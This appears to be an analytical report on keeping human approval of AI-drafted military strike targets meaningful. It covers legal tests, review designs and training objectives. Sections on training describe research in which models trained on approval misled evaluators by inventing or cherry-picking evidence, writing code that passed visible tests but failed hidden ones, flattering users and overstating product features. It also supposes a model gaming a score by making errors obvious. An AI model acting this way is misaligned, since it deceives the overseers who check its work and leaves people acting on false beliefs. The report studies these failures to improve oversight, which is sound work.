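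If officers checked each name from Lavender, the Israeli scoring system, as briefly as +972's sources described, they drew very strongly on its score. On the reasoning in SCHUFA, the decision was made when the software produced a score above the cut-off, and the officer's approval only carried it out. That directs attention to whoever built the list and set the cut-off, which is also where Simpson and Müller would look for responsibility.

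The warehouse fits less well because SCHUFA's score was fully automated and concerned a person, whereas the warehouse draft concerns a building and includes the work of analysts, weaponeers and lawyers. A commander might still approve the draft unchanged, but someone could have made a real decision earlier.

The analogy can only be a thought experiment, because the GDPR does not cover national security. It also fails because the protections in Article 22 depend on a living person who can ask for reasons and demand a review, which the families in the flats cannot do.

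The court's test is also limited because it measures how much people rely on a score and ignores whether they should. If nearly all the drafts were sound, a commander could approve nearly all of them and still have judged each one. A high approval rate is therefore a good reason to investigate, but it cannot show by itself that the draft was in effect the decision.

Calling the draft "the decision" gives the borrower rights against SCHUFA under data protection law, but in IHL, where the duties fall on people, it means that nobody made the judgment the law requires. Letting the approver use that as an excuse would be perverse.

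### Whether oversight rules make things worse

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green objects to this whole approach. Green surveyed 41 such policies and found two faults. Research on automation bias and on combined human and machine decisions suggests that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect. The policies therefore legitimise faulty or controversial tools without fixing them, because an agency can answer any complaint about the software by pointing to the person who has the final say. On this view, requiring "meaningful" oversight specifies more precisely what policymakers want but does not make people able to provide it.

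Admiral Cooper's promise that humans will always make the final decisions is open to this criticism. The promise may be true, but the public cannot learn from it how many bad drafts those humans stop.

Green would put the burden of proof on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed. The public or its representatives would then review the case and could reject it.

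The legal scholar Johann Laux replied in a 2023 article on institutionalised distrust and the AI Act that overseers fail partly because they lack competence or have bad incentives, and that institutions can be designed to address both. Laux suggests, for example, that overseers serve limited terms and make some decisions collectively. The legal tests are also defensible as a minimum. Without a rule against token review, the Amsterdam court would have had more trouble rejecting Uber's review, and many agencies would have kept the software anyway and dropped the reviewer.

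This defence is fairly convincing for loans and jobs, because drivers and borrowers can go to court and force an organisation to show what its reviewers did. It is much weaker for air strikes, where the file is secret and the people most affected may be dead. Green's demand for evidence in advance therefore matters more for armed forces than for the civilian agencies it was meant for. Before fielding the software, a force would have to show that officers working at the planned pace catch enough of the software's unsound drafts. No such evidence for Maven appears to be public.

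## Review procedures that make people think before they approve

A force that had to produce such evidence would also want ways to catch more unsound drafts, and several of these do not require changing the model. They change what approvers see and in what order, how many drafts they get, and who else reviews them. Nearly all the trials of these methods are civilian. Kahn and colleagues describe the evidence on how armed forces interact with AI as limited, and their own experiments measured bias without testing a remedy. *Bias Vs. Bots* proposes an officer course built around a fictional operation but does not test it. The Israeli experiment that added source data to proposed strikes comes closest to a military trial, but it measured willingness to approve strikes, not how many bad ones people caught.

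### Answering before the machine does

An officer who has already written "probably a depot, not sure it's in use" can compare that assessment with a draft that reads "active missile store". Researchers call a step like this a cognitive forcing function because it makes people think before they accept an answer.

In the best-known test, reported in *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had less. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to give their own answer first, click to see the advice, or wait 30 seconds for it.

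When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw the advice at once followed it 64 per cent of the time, and people with a forcing step followed it 48 per cent of the time. The forcing steps raised correct answers on these questions from 8 to 27 per cent. People with no AI got 49 per cent right, so the forcing steps recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to bad advice. Across all the questions the two groups did about equally well (56 and 57 per cent), which implies that forcing made people use good advice slightly less. That is probably a good trade for strikes, for the same reason that a few extra refusals can be. The three forcing steps didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is the best of them. People who liked and trusted the system more also did worse when it was wrong, which is a reason not to choose an approver's screen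 by officers' preferences.

A trial with doctors was less encouraging. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, had 70 American doctors work through written cases. Doctors scored 75 per cent without AI, 82 per cent when they answered before seeing the AI's analysis, and 85 per cent when the AI went first. The last two scores did not differ significantly, but the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored about 90 per cent, so deferring to it usually helped. The trial offers little evidence about catching an AI's mistakes, but it does show that answering first can lower doctors' scores when the AI is good.

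In the same study, when the AI was given the doctor's answers, its own list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48 per cent of a sample of cases, compared with 3 per cent when it wasn't. An officer's first answer therefore has to be kept from the software until the draft is finished, or the draft may just repeat it.

Among doctors who followed the instructions, answering before seeing the AI's result took 92 seconds longer per case, which is more than the 72 seconds an approver might have for the entire decision. But it gives the force a record of the approver's own judgment. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then looking for changes from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right.

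None of this helps if the officer's first answer comes from the same old label as the draft. For the barracks that is now a school, they would write "barracks" and their answer would match the draft. It would be better to have the officer start from a recent photograph, or to ask them what they need to know (how old is the picture, who lives nearby?) before they open the draft. They could then see which of their questions the draft leaves unanswered. Nobody seems to have tested this version.

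### Questions on the way to the button

A less demanding procedure lets people read the draft, then requires them to answer a question about it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested this with 214 people who reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, another had to say what would happen if the most important step failed, a third had to do both, and a control group only had to click "Proceed".

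No question was significantly better than the button at stopping people from accepting faulty drafts. The group asked about assumptions accepted the fewest and the what-if group the most. But a statistical model that adjusted for differences between people and tasks found the assumptions group less accurate than the control group. This evidence doesn't justify adding either question to an approver's screen. People also saw the questions only after they had read and rated the draft, so they already had an opinion to defend.

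*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with a worse result, in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients and three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. That task is closer to an approver's than swapping ingredients is, since it requires an uncertain judgment about danger. *Who Does What?*, a 2026 review of the roles people give language models, notes findings that forcing steps can make automation bias worse, and mentions alert fatigue among doctors. If a pop-up appeared on every draft, approvers would soon click through it without thinking.

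Making an AI's draft easier to check may work better than asking reviewers to think harder. According to *AI Watchdog*, five studies with 731 people found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task unaided. A dated photograph beside the words "missile store" meets that condition, unlike a question about assumptions.

Changing the wording on a review screen adds no time to the review. Vicente and Matute, in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, gave people doing a medical task the AI's error percentage, framed as either accuracy or risk of error, and found that emphasising the risk helped more. A screen could show "one draft in ten is wrong" instead of "90 per cent accurate". The benefit may be modest, since warnings did not help people using biased writing assistants.

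### Evidence without a recommendation

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposed a larger change called evaluative AI. The software may rule out unlikely options or suggest new ones, but it doesn't have to recommend any. The person picks a hypothesis and asks the software for evidence for and against it.

For the warehouse, the officer could ask about "missiles inside", "missiles gone" and "never a missile store", and see that the lorries are about equally strong evidence for the first and the last. The officer could also add a hypothesis that the software hadn't offered. Asking "is it a school?" about the building at Minab would have made the software look for evidence such as the business listings that Reuters found.

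Trials have had mixed results on whether people use the evidence. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, found that this approach made decisions more accurate and reduced reliance on the AI, compared with either a recommendation or an explanation alone. Under-reliance was slightly higher than with recommendations. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no significant improvement, and its participants engaged little with the evidence. A list of pros and cons can't help someone who only checks which column is longer. The software also still selects the evidence, so reviewers won't see a record it leaves out unless somebody asks a question that brings it up.

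A simpler version removes the AI's recommendation and leaves only a description. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to mental health emergencies. Without AI, their decisions were unbiased. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups sent the police more often to African-American and Muslim men. When the same kind of AI only attached a descriptive flag, people kept to their original, unbiased decisions. In the barracks case, the draft would say "identification last confirmed 2017" instead of "recommend strike", which an officer can read just as quickly.

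### A second reviewer who has not seen the draft

Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, had people search 320 images for a rare letter, in a task modelled on reading mammograms. People working alone found 40 per cent of the targets. Pairs who worked one after the other, without seeing each other's marks, found 71 per cent between them but raised more false alarms, 3.0 per pair compared with 1.6 per person working alone. In another experiment, the second inspectors could see marks that supposedly came from their partner, and they spent less time searching. Those pairs still did better than people working alone, so a second review is useful even when the reviewer has seen the first verdict.

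The same tendency shows up in real clinics. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, studied 1.1 million women in England. When the first reader wanted to call a woman back after her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7 per cent of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8 per cent if they couldn't. The centres chose whether to hide the decision, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap. Hiding it made no clear difference to how many cancers the screening found. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* found that second readers in Scotland agreed more often with a more experienced colleague. On a targeting staff, where a captain may be checking a colonel's decision, the second reviewer shouldn't know who the first reviewer was.

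Adding a second reviewer catches more errors but also leads to more wrong refusals. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, which covered 99,013 screenings, a second reader found 82 more cancers and called back 530 more women who turned out not to have cancer. The approver from earlier caught 6 of 10 unsound drafts and refused 20 of 90 sound ones. If two such people review independently and either can stop a strike, they catch 84 per cent of the unsound drafts but refuse about 36 of the 90 sound ones. English screening centres send disagreements to a third reader or a panel, and a force could do the same when it has time.

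When two readers check a mammogram, both look at the woman's own images. A second targeting reviewer likewise needs evidence from outside the shared folder, such as a new picture. The reviewer also needs an open question, such as "What is this building?" rather than "Is this still a barracks?"

### Caps on approvals

Nobody seems to have run an experiment on capping strike approvals. The usual argument for a cap is that fatigue worsens judgment, but the best evidence for this is weaker than one would expect. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, followed 360 experts reading over a million women's mammograms. The experts found cancers as reliably at the 200th case after a break as at the start. They also sped up from 74 to 55 seconds per woman and called back 3.2 per cent of women instead of 4.7, mostly because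 they raised fewer false alarms.

Those experts chose their own pace and breaks, which an approver facing a queue can't do. The falling call-back rate should also worry a targeting staff, because it is equivalent to an officer refusing less often as the night goes on. Cancer detection did not fall with the call-back rate in England, but a Norwegian study that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe found that detection fell slightly over the first 100 cases.

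The better argument for a cap is that it protects review time. At ten minutes each, an officer can approve 48 strikes in an eight-hour shift, not 400, and with a cap of 48, working faster would not allow any more. The cap should count buildings, or staff will put 200 of them into one draft. It should also count only approvals, so that refusals don't use it up. With such a cap, the force needs about eight times as many approvers or must strike fewer targets. A commander who wants more targets may also raise the cap.

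### Planted unsound drafts

Airports can check whether baggage screeners are paying attention. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun or bomb to the image of a real bag, then tells the screener whether they caught it. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that this exposes screeners to threats more often and gives each screener a score. At many airports, screeners who score below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

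People are more likely to miss things they rarely see. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which searchers found a smaller share of targets when 2 per cent of images contained one than when 50 per cent did. Searchers also raised fewer false alarms when targets were rare, so making unsound drafts more common by planting some would probably lead officers to refuse more sound ones.

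A force could test its officers by planting drafts that contain a known factual error, such as a school still listed as a barracks, or that omit a crucial fact. It couldn't plant a wrong answer on proportionality, because experts don't agree on the right one. It should also include drafts it knows are sound, since an officer who refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

A short test gives only a rough estimate of one officer's catch rate, the share of unsound drafts the officer rejects. If an officer rejects 16 of 20 planted drafts, the observed catch rate is 80 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 56 to 94 per cent, so the officer may miss nearly half of unsound drafts or very few. With a pass mark of 15, an officer with a true catch rate of 80 per cent would fail about one time in five, and one with a true rate of 60 per cent would pass about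 one time in eight. Catching 160 of 200 narrows the interval to about 74 to 85 per cent, but at four planted drafts a shift, that test takes fifty shifts instead of five.

The force can learn how well its procedure works much sooner. If 20 officers each review 20 planted drafts and together catch 320 of the 400, the interval for the catch rate is about 76 to 84 per cent after the same five shifts. This assumes that the officers don't all get the same 20 drafts, because the result would then depend heavily on how hard those drafts were. Green's demand for evidence in advance requires pooled results of this kind, which a force could collect in exercises before it fields the software.

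A screener who misses a planted gun does no harm, because the gun was never in the bag, but if an officer approves a planted strike on a school in live use and the order goes out, people die. Tagging the draft as a test is not safe enough, because someone may lose the tag. It would be safer to require a release code for every strike, and to have a separate office issue the code after approval but never for a planted draft. A fault would then stop a real strike instead of launching a false one. Planted targets must also stay out of the shared target database, or another headquarters could find one there and prepare a strike on it, believing it was real.

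Reviewers learn to spot tests. Screeners in Riz à Porta and colleagues' study judged that 34 per cent of planted images had visible flaws or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65 per cent of images with loose items in a tray but only 8 per cent of those with bags. Screeners at the airport studied caught 88 per cent of planted threats, whereas in an undercover operation that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite, screeners missed over 70 per cent of mock weapons and explosives. The two figures come from different tests, so they don't measure how much planted images inflate a screener's score, but a high score on planted cases isn't enough to show that a reviewer will catch real ones.

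Tests may be easier to disguise in text than in X-rays. The testers could copy a real folder, remove the utility company's records, and let the usual software write the draft, so that it reads like the others. The harder problem is that officers who know that tests exist may approve a draft they find odd, thinking that if it is a test, nobody gets hurt. The rules would have to treat that approval exactly like a real one.

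### When the target is about to move

If the trucks have started their engines, a staff can't wait for a full written answer, a comparison of hypotheses or a third reader to settle a disagreement. Those steps fit only planned strikes. Planting false drafts in live reviews also fits only planned strikes, because a separate office needs time to hold those drafts back.

Descriptive flags, visible dates and plainly stated error rates still work when time is short because they add almost nothing to read. A second reviewer can also work if both people look at the same time and the question is narrow. Cymek's participants spent only seven to nine seconds on each image, and answering "do you see any civilians?" about one fresh picture takes little longer. The force can set a cap before the shift begins, and officers can practise on planted drafts in a simulator the week before.

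Time pressure is also partly a choice. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes a researcher who expects professionals in high-stakes fields to be more willing than consumers to accept steps that slow them down. That may be true of officers, but the bypassed warnings before the Minab strike suggest that the people who set their deadlines could be less willing. If a commander can switch off a step to meet a deadline, it will probably be missing on the opening day of a war, when the target list is longest.

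## Training a model to support the reviewer's own judgment

A commander can switch off a step on a review screen in seconds but has much less control over how the developer trained the model that writes the drafts. Training helps determine whether a draft about the old barracks opens with the date of the identification or with a confident description of a naval base. Much of today's training rewards answers that people like, and an approver may like a misleading draft.

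### How approval becomes the goal

Developers first train a language model to predict text, using a huge collection of writing. They then usually turn it into an assistant with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same request and choose the one they prefer, thousands of times. Developers use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which scores any answer by how likely people are to prefer it. They then adjust the language model over many rounds of trial and error so that its answers earn higher scores.

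Suppose a rater compares two drafts about the warehouse. One reads "Active missile store, three launch vehicles present", and the other "Possibly a missile store, but the newest evidence from inside is three weeks old". A rater in a hurry may prefer the first because it is clearer. If enough raters do, the reward model learns to score confident wording highly, and the assistant learns to write it. Raters also won't penalize an omission they can't notice, so a draft that leaves out the block of flats may score better than one that mentions it and makes the decision harder.

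*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time thinks it is correct, and whether the reward model predicts that people will approve of it. Developers want correct answers, but the training directly raises only the predicted approval.

Earlier research, summarised in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), found that people also tend to prefer answers that match their own beliefs, and that training on such preferences sometimes sacrificed truth for agreement. Researchers call this sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model excessively flattering. On a targeting staff, a commander who types "looks like a barracks to me" could get back a draft that lists reasons to think the building is a barracks.

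### What training on approval did to the catch rate

Wen and colleagues tested whether this kind of training makes people worse at checking. One small model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. Paid evaluators judged each model's output before and after RLHF. They had three minutes for an answer and ten for a program, and they earned more when they judged correctly.

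After the training, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the output, but its accuracy barely improved. The table shows the share of wrong output they accepted.

| Task | What the training rewarded | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Predicted ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

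The catch rate is the remainder, so in the first row it fell from 59 to 35 per cent. The evaluators still used the full three minutes on the questions, and they spent slightly longer on the programs after the training, so the fall wasn't due to less effort. The trained models' work had become harder to check. The question-answering model invented or cherry-picked more convincing evidence, and it stopped contradicting itself. The programming model wrote tangled code that still passed the tests people tend to write. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluators tried but only 27 per cent of the full set, while the earlier version's program had passed 58 per cent.

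These results are somewhat dated, because the models had about seven billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and developers have since added rewards that a computer can check and training data generated from written principles. But *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) says that human feedback still plays a central role in training, so the incentive remains. Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness, and those models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the problem was the reward, not reinforcement learning itself.

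A later paper, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), varied when the rating was given. It trained shopping assistants on ratings from a simulated customer, who rated the conversation either as soon as it ended or after seeing a simulated outcome, such as a television arriving without the 8K resolution the customer needed. Training on the immediate ratings taught the assistant to claim that products had features they lacked.

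Human shoppers were about equally satisfied with the two assistants at first (3.74 and 3.69 out of 5). Once they learned whether their purchases met the requirements, their ratings of the first assistant fell to 2.65, and 64 per cent regretted the decision, compared with 23 per cent for the second assistant. On the researchers' measure of how well the purchase served the shopper, the first assistant's customers averaged −0.16, which is worse than the 0 they would have scored by buying nothing. An approver is in the same position as these customers, because they judge the draft before anyone knows what was in the building.

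### Rewarding the decision instead

An alternative is to reward a draft according to the decision that a person reaches after reading it. Developers would collect target files for which the truth is known, let the model draft from them, have people approve or refuse the drafts, and reward the model when those decisions were right. An illustrative formula, which no developer is known to use, might be:

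Score = A + (C − F) − k × T

- A is accuracy, the share of all drafts on which the person's final decision was right.
- C is the catch rate on unsound drafts.
- F is the false-rejection rate on sound drafts.
- T is the average time per draft in minutes.
- k is the price that the force puts on a minute, in the same units as the rest of the score.

The middle part, C − F, identifies nominal approval. Someone who approves everything has a catch rate and a false-rejection rate of zero, so C − F is zero. It is also zero for someone who refuses everything, and on average for someone who refuses three drafts in ten at random. It is positive only if the reviewer refuses unsound drafts more often than sound ones.

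The earlier approver, who rejects 6 of 10 unsound drafts and 20 of 90 sound ones, has an accuracy of 0.76 and a C − F of 0.38, for a score of 1.14 before the time penalty. Someone who approves all 100 gets 0.90 for accuracy and 0 for C − F. If the careful approver takes ten minutes per draft and the other takes 20 seconds, the careful one scores higher only when k is below about 0.025 per minute. Above that value, the formula rewards a model for helping people sign faster.

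The weights also determine how many wrongful refusals one catch is worth. With these 100 drafts, catching one more unsound draft adds 0.11 to the score and refusing one more sound draft subtracts 0.02, so a catch counts as much as about five wrongful refusals. That may be far too low if the unsound draft is for a strike on a school. A government should choose the ratio openly, because otherwise an engineer will set it without meaning to.

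The formula also works only for questions with a known answer. It can reward a draft that helps people notice the block of flats, but it can't reward the right answer on whether two deaths are excessive, because experts don't agree on one.

### Drafts that give readers accurate odds

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) came close to this idea by rewarding text according to the predictions readers make from it. A forecaster is calibrated if events they call 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time. Band and colleagues call a model calibrated if its text lets readers make calibrated forecasts.

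The researchers trained the model in two stages. First, they sampled many answers to the same request from a model, had another model summarise them by turning frequencies into statements of confidence, and trained the model to write such summaries. If most of the sampled paragraphs named one book and a few named another, the summary gave both with rough odds. Second, they used reinforcement learning, where the reward was the logarithm of the probability that a simulated reader assigned to the true answer.

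Because the score is logarithmic, a draft does best on average when it leads readers to the accurate probability. Suppose that 70 in 100 buildings with evidence like the warehouse's hold missiles. A draft that leads readers to say 70 per cent scores an average of −0.61. One that leaves them at 50 per cent scores −0.69, and one that leads them to say 95 per cent scores −0.93, because the logarithm heavily penalises the 30 confident mistakes.

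Human readers' stated confidence differed from their actual accuracy by an average of 0.12, compared with 0.40 when they read text from a model trained only to be factually correct. They were right about 60 per cent of the time with either model, so the improvement was that they better judged when to doubt the text. An officer who reads "about 60 per cent likely to be in use" has a reason to ask for a new picture that "active missile store" would not give.

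The gap grew as the questions moved away from the trivia used in training. With a simulated reader, it was 0.11 on trivia, 0.21 on science questions and 0.34 on biomedical ones, though still well below the gap for the comparison model. A targeting model trained in peacetime exercises would probably also become less reliable in a real war. Band and colleagues also told readers to ignore what they already knew, to measure the effect of the text alone. Approvers need to use what they know. An officer who remembers seeing children at the barracks shouldn't dismiss that memory because the model's paragraph is well calibrated.

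### Training on what people decided

The closest match to the decision-quality objective is an experiment by Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*. Participants judged whether a short social-media post came from a person or an AI. The software offered hints, such as advice to look for informal emotive language, but never gave a verdict.

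Shu and colleagues collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers, who were right only 51.3 per cent of the time with ordinary AI-written hints. They used these decisions to train a small network to predict how people will respond to a given post and hint. They then trained a language model to write hints, rewarding it when the network predicted that people would reach the right answer.

In a randomised trial with 693 new volunteers, people given the new hints answered correctly 63.7 per cent of the time. The best alternative, which replaced the human decisions with an AI's imitation of them, reached 55.1 per cent. Hints trained on an AI judge's preferences reached 51.0 per cent, about the same as guessing. If we treat the AI-written posts as the unsound drafts, people caught 63 per cent of them with the new hints and under half with any of the others.

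It is less clear that the volunteers were judging for themselves. A hint to look for "neatly balanced emotional contrasts" more or less reveals that an AI wrote the post. An AI that took the test in place of a volunteer was right 76.4 per cent of the time, so part of the improvement may come from people picking up the model's opinion from its wording.

This points to a weakness in the objective. If a model is right more often than its reviewers, it can raise their accuracy just by getting them to agree with it, but approval from reviewers who always agree is still nominal, however accurate the model is. The term C − F helps only if the tests contain enough drafts on which the model is wrong. The model can't warn of errors it hasn't detected, but it can learn habits that expose them, such as giving dates and sources for everything. Those habits would help an officer with the barracks even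 if the model had high confidence that the building was still a barracks.

### When to hand over, and what kind of help to give

Another family of methods trains a system to identify cases that a person would judge better. In 2020 Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag gave a classifier the extra option of passing a case to an expert. Training penalises the system for its own mistakes on the cases it keeps and for the expert's mistakes on the cases it passes on, so it should learn to pass on the cases where the expert is more likely to be right. Their tests relied largely on simulated experts. In 2023 Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues tried a related method on past British mammograms and reported 25 per cent fewer false alarms than the usual double reading, with no more missed cancers.

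A person has to decide every strike, but a force could use this method to choose which drafts get ten minutes of review. It would then depend on the system to identify the drafts it is likely to get wrong. An overconfident system, like the US Air Force's experimental targeting program, would flag very few. A nine-year-old label in an official database also looks like solid evidence, so the software might not flag the barracks, and the approver might then give it only 20 seconds.

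Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a system to choose which kind of help to give. They recorded 142 people making decisions about exercise prescriptions with four types of assistance chosen at random, including explanations without a recommendation and advice only on request. The system learned from those records which type suited which person and case. In two experiments, with 316 and 964 people, the version trained for accuracy led to significantly better decisions than the other kinds of support. A version trained to help people learn the task improved learning only for people who don't much enjoy hard thinking, and only in the first experiment.

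A targeting system could learn in the same way to withhold its recommendation when its confidence is low. Letting officers choose whether to see the recommendation might not work as well, because Buçinca and colleagues found that when advice came only on request, people who dislike effortful thinking rarely asked for it.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) proposes that an assistant should write only the predictable parts of a text and leave the important choices to the person. Its method takes the longest continuation to which a language model still assigns a high probability, then stops. In a target file, this would suit coordinates and distances, but it could also fill in the judgment on proportionality, which should be left to the commander. If commanders have written "not excessive" in 500 consecutive files, those words are very predictable, and the assistant would write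 them. Someone would have to mark the sentence on proportionality as off limits.

### Two models arguing before a judge

In debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. The debaters could quote the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent when they had only the question. Judges became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, for example by having each write several arguments and using only the most convincing. Wen and colleagues found that people became less accurate when a single model became more persuasive, probably because no second model argued against it.

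Newer trials of debate are mostly encouraging, with limits. Later in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that AI judges answered questions more accurately after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser assigned to argue for one side. Debate improved on the judges' unaided answers only when the debaters had a text that the judges lacked. In 2025, Salman Rahman and colleagues found that human judges assessed disputed claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after hearing from one AI adviser.

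An approver resembles Khan's judges, because the models have read the whole folder and the approver hasn't. One model could argue that the warehouse holds missiles and the other that it doesn't, each pointing to dated images. But in Khan's experiment the story contained the answer. If the folder doesn't contain the utility company's records, neither model can quote them. A debate also takes time to read, and when the draft is sound, one model still has to argue that it's wrong, which may lead approvers to reject more sound drafts. Wen and colleagues say that most studies of AI help for human evaluators haven't tested it on subtle, misleading errors, which are the ones an approver most needs to catch.

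### Written principles and tests of behaviour

Developers also publish guidelines on how their models should behave, and use them to generate training examples or to have one model grade another's answers. OpenAI's Model Spec tells its models not to be sycophantic. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 calls for "fostering independent thinking over reliance on Claude" and respecting people's right to reach their own conclusions. It covers the company's general-access models, and Anthropic says in it that some specialised models don't fully fit, so an armed force can't assume that the version of Claude on its classified network follows the public text.

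A principle can also produce text that looks supportive without helping anyone decide. In Shu and colleagues' trial, the AI judge preferred hints suggesting a human author in over 83 per cent of cases even when an AI had written the post. A model that grades drafts for "supporting independent judgment" could make a similar mistake by rewarding phrases like "the final decision is yours".

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on six behaviours, using 3,000 simulated requests. Another model marked each answer by subtracting points for specific faults. Two of the behaviours bear on approvals. The first is leaving an important life decision to the user, who has asked the model to make it and promised to act on the answer. Models scored 39 per cent on average, and typically expressed hesitation but still recommended a course of action. The second is asking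 a clarifying question when the request lacks crucial information. The average was 24 per cent, though four of the newest models scored between 62 and 81 per cent.

The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave quite differently, but the instability of the results is still useful to a buyer, more so than the scores themselves. One Claude model scored 67 per cent on clarifying questions, but its score dropped with almost any addition to the request, including a word limit. On keeping social boundaries, models in the Claude 3.5 family scored around 90 per cent, while their Claude 4 successors scored between 12 and 24 per cent. A force that tests a model's behaviour would have to repeat the tests after every update, using the exact instructions that its own software adds.

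Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, used AI models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for signs that an exchange could distort someone's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, those involving beliefs, appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but under 1 per cent of those about software.

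More worryingly, in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more thumbs-up than average. They got fewer when there was evidence that the user had acted on the AI's advice against their own values, often because the user said they regretted it. But users who had come to believe something false still rated the conversation highly, presumably because they didn't know it was false. An officer who has accepted a false label is in the same position, so a force shouldn't train its software on officers' satisfaction.

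Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model of the kind used to train Claude, on 360 requests designed to elicit answers that take over someone's judgment. Users seemed to prefer answers like these, but choosing the responses that the reward model scored highest made such answers neither much more nor much less common.

### A target-file assistant

Suppose a force wants an assistant that states the age of its data, names the strongest reason against the strike, and asks for the officer's own view before showing the draft. For the barracks, the officer would first see a recent photograph and the question "What is this building, and what would you need to know to be sure?" After the officer had answered, the draft would appear:

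"The building is listed as a naval barracks, which was last confirmed in 2017. The strongest reason against approval is that a fence now separates the building from the base, and the yard has markings like a sports field. I propose confirming the building's current use before approval."

The force doesn't need to train a model to print the date, because an ordinary program can copy it from the database and block any draft that lacks a date. The opening question can also be a fixed part of the screen, as long as the software finishes the draft before it receives the answer.

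Choosing the strongest reason against a strike is different because it depends on the file. A model trained on approval might write "civilian presence can never be fully excluded" every time, which is true but useless. The decision-quality score would give that sentence no credit, because it would sway officers equally on sound and unsound drafts and would take time to read. Pointing to the sports field would raise the score, because it makes officers refuse this draft but not the next one.

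Trainers could start from archived folders whose facts have been established, and make some unsound by restoring an outdated label or removing a record. Officers would review the resulting drafts in exercises, and their decisions would train a network like Shu and colleagues' to predict what other officers would do. New officers would then compare the trained assistant with the old one on folders that neither assistant had seen. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 60 to 70 per cent in the share of unsound drafts that officers catch, the force would need about 360 reviews of unsound drafts for each version. It would also need reviews of sound drafts, to check that officers weren't just refusing more.

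### What could go wrong

Collecting enough human decisions would be expensive. Shu and colleagues used about 21,000, which at ten minutes each would take about 440 eight-hour shifts. Developers will be tempted to use simulated officers instead. This seems to work when the reviewer only has to read, since Band and colleagues trained on a simulated reader and real readers still benefited. It works much less well when the reviewer has to notice something. In Shu and colleagues' trial, hints trained on simulated people lost most of the benefit, and the simulated people were far better at the task than real ones. Simulated officers also don't get tired on a night shift. Simulation can reduce the number of human reviews, but the final test has to use real officers working at the planned pace.

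A model that earns points when people catch unsound drafts could also learn to exploit the score by making its mistakes obvious, for example by putting the barracks in the wrong country. The catch rate would rise without making anyone safer. Trainers can reduce this risk by putting the errors in the folders and scoring the model separately for any errors it adds. They would still have to read samples of the drafts, though Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a persuasive model can be misled too.

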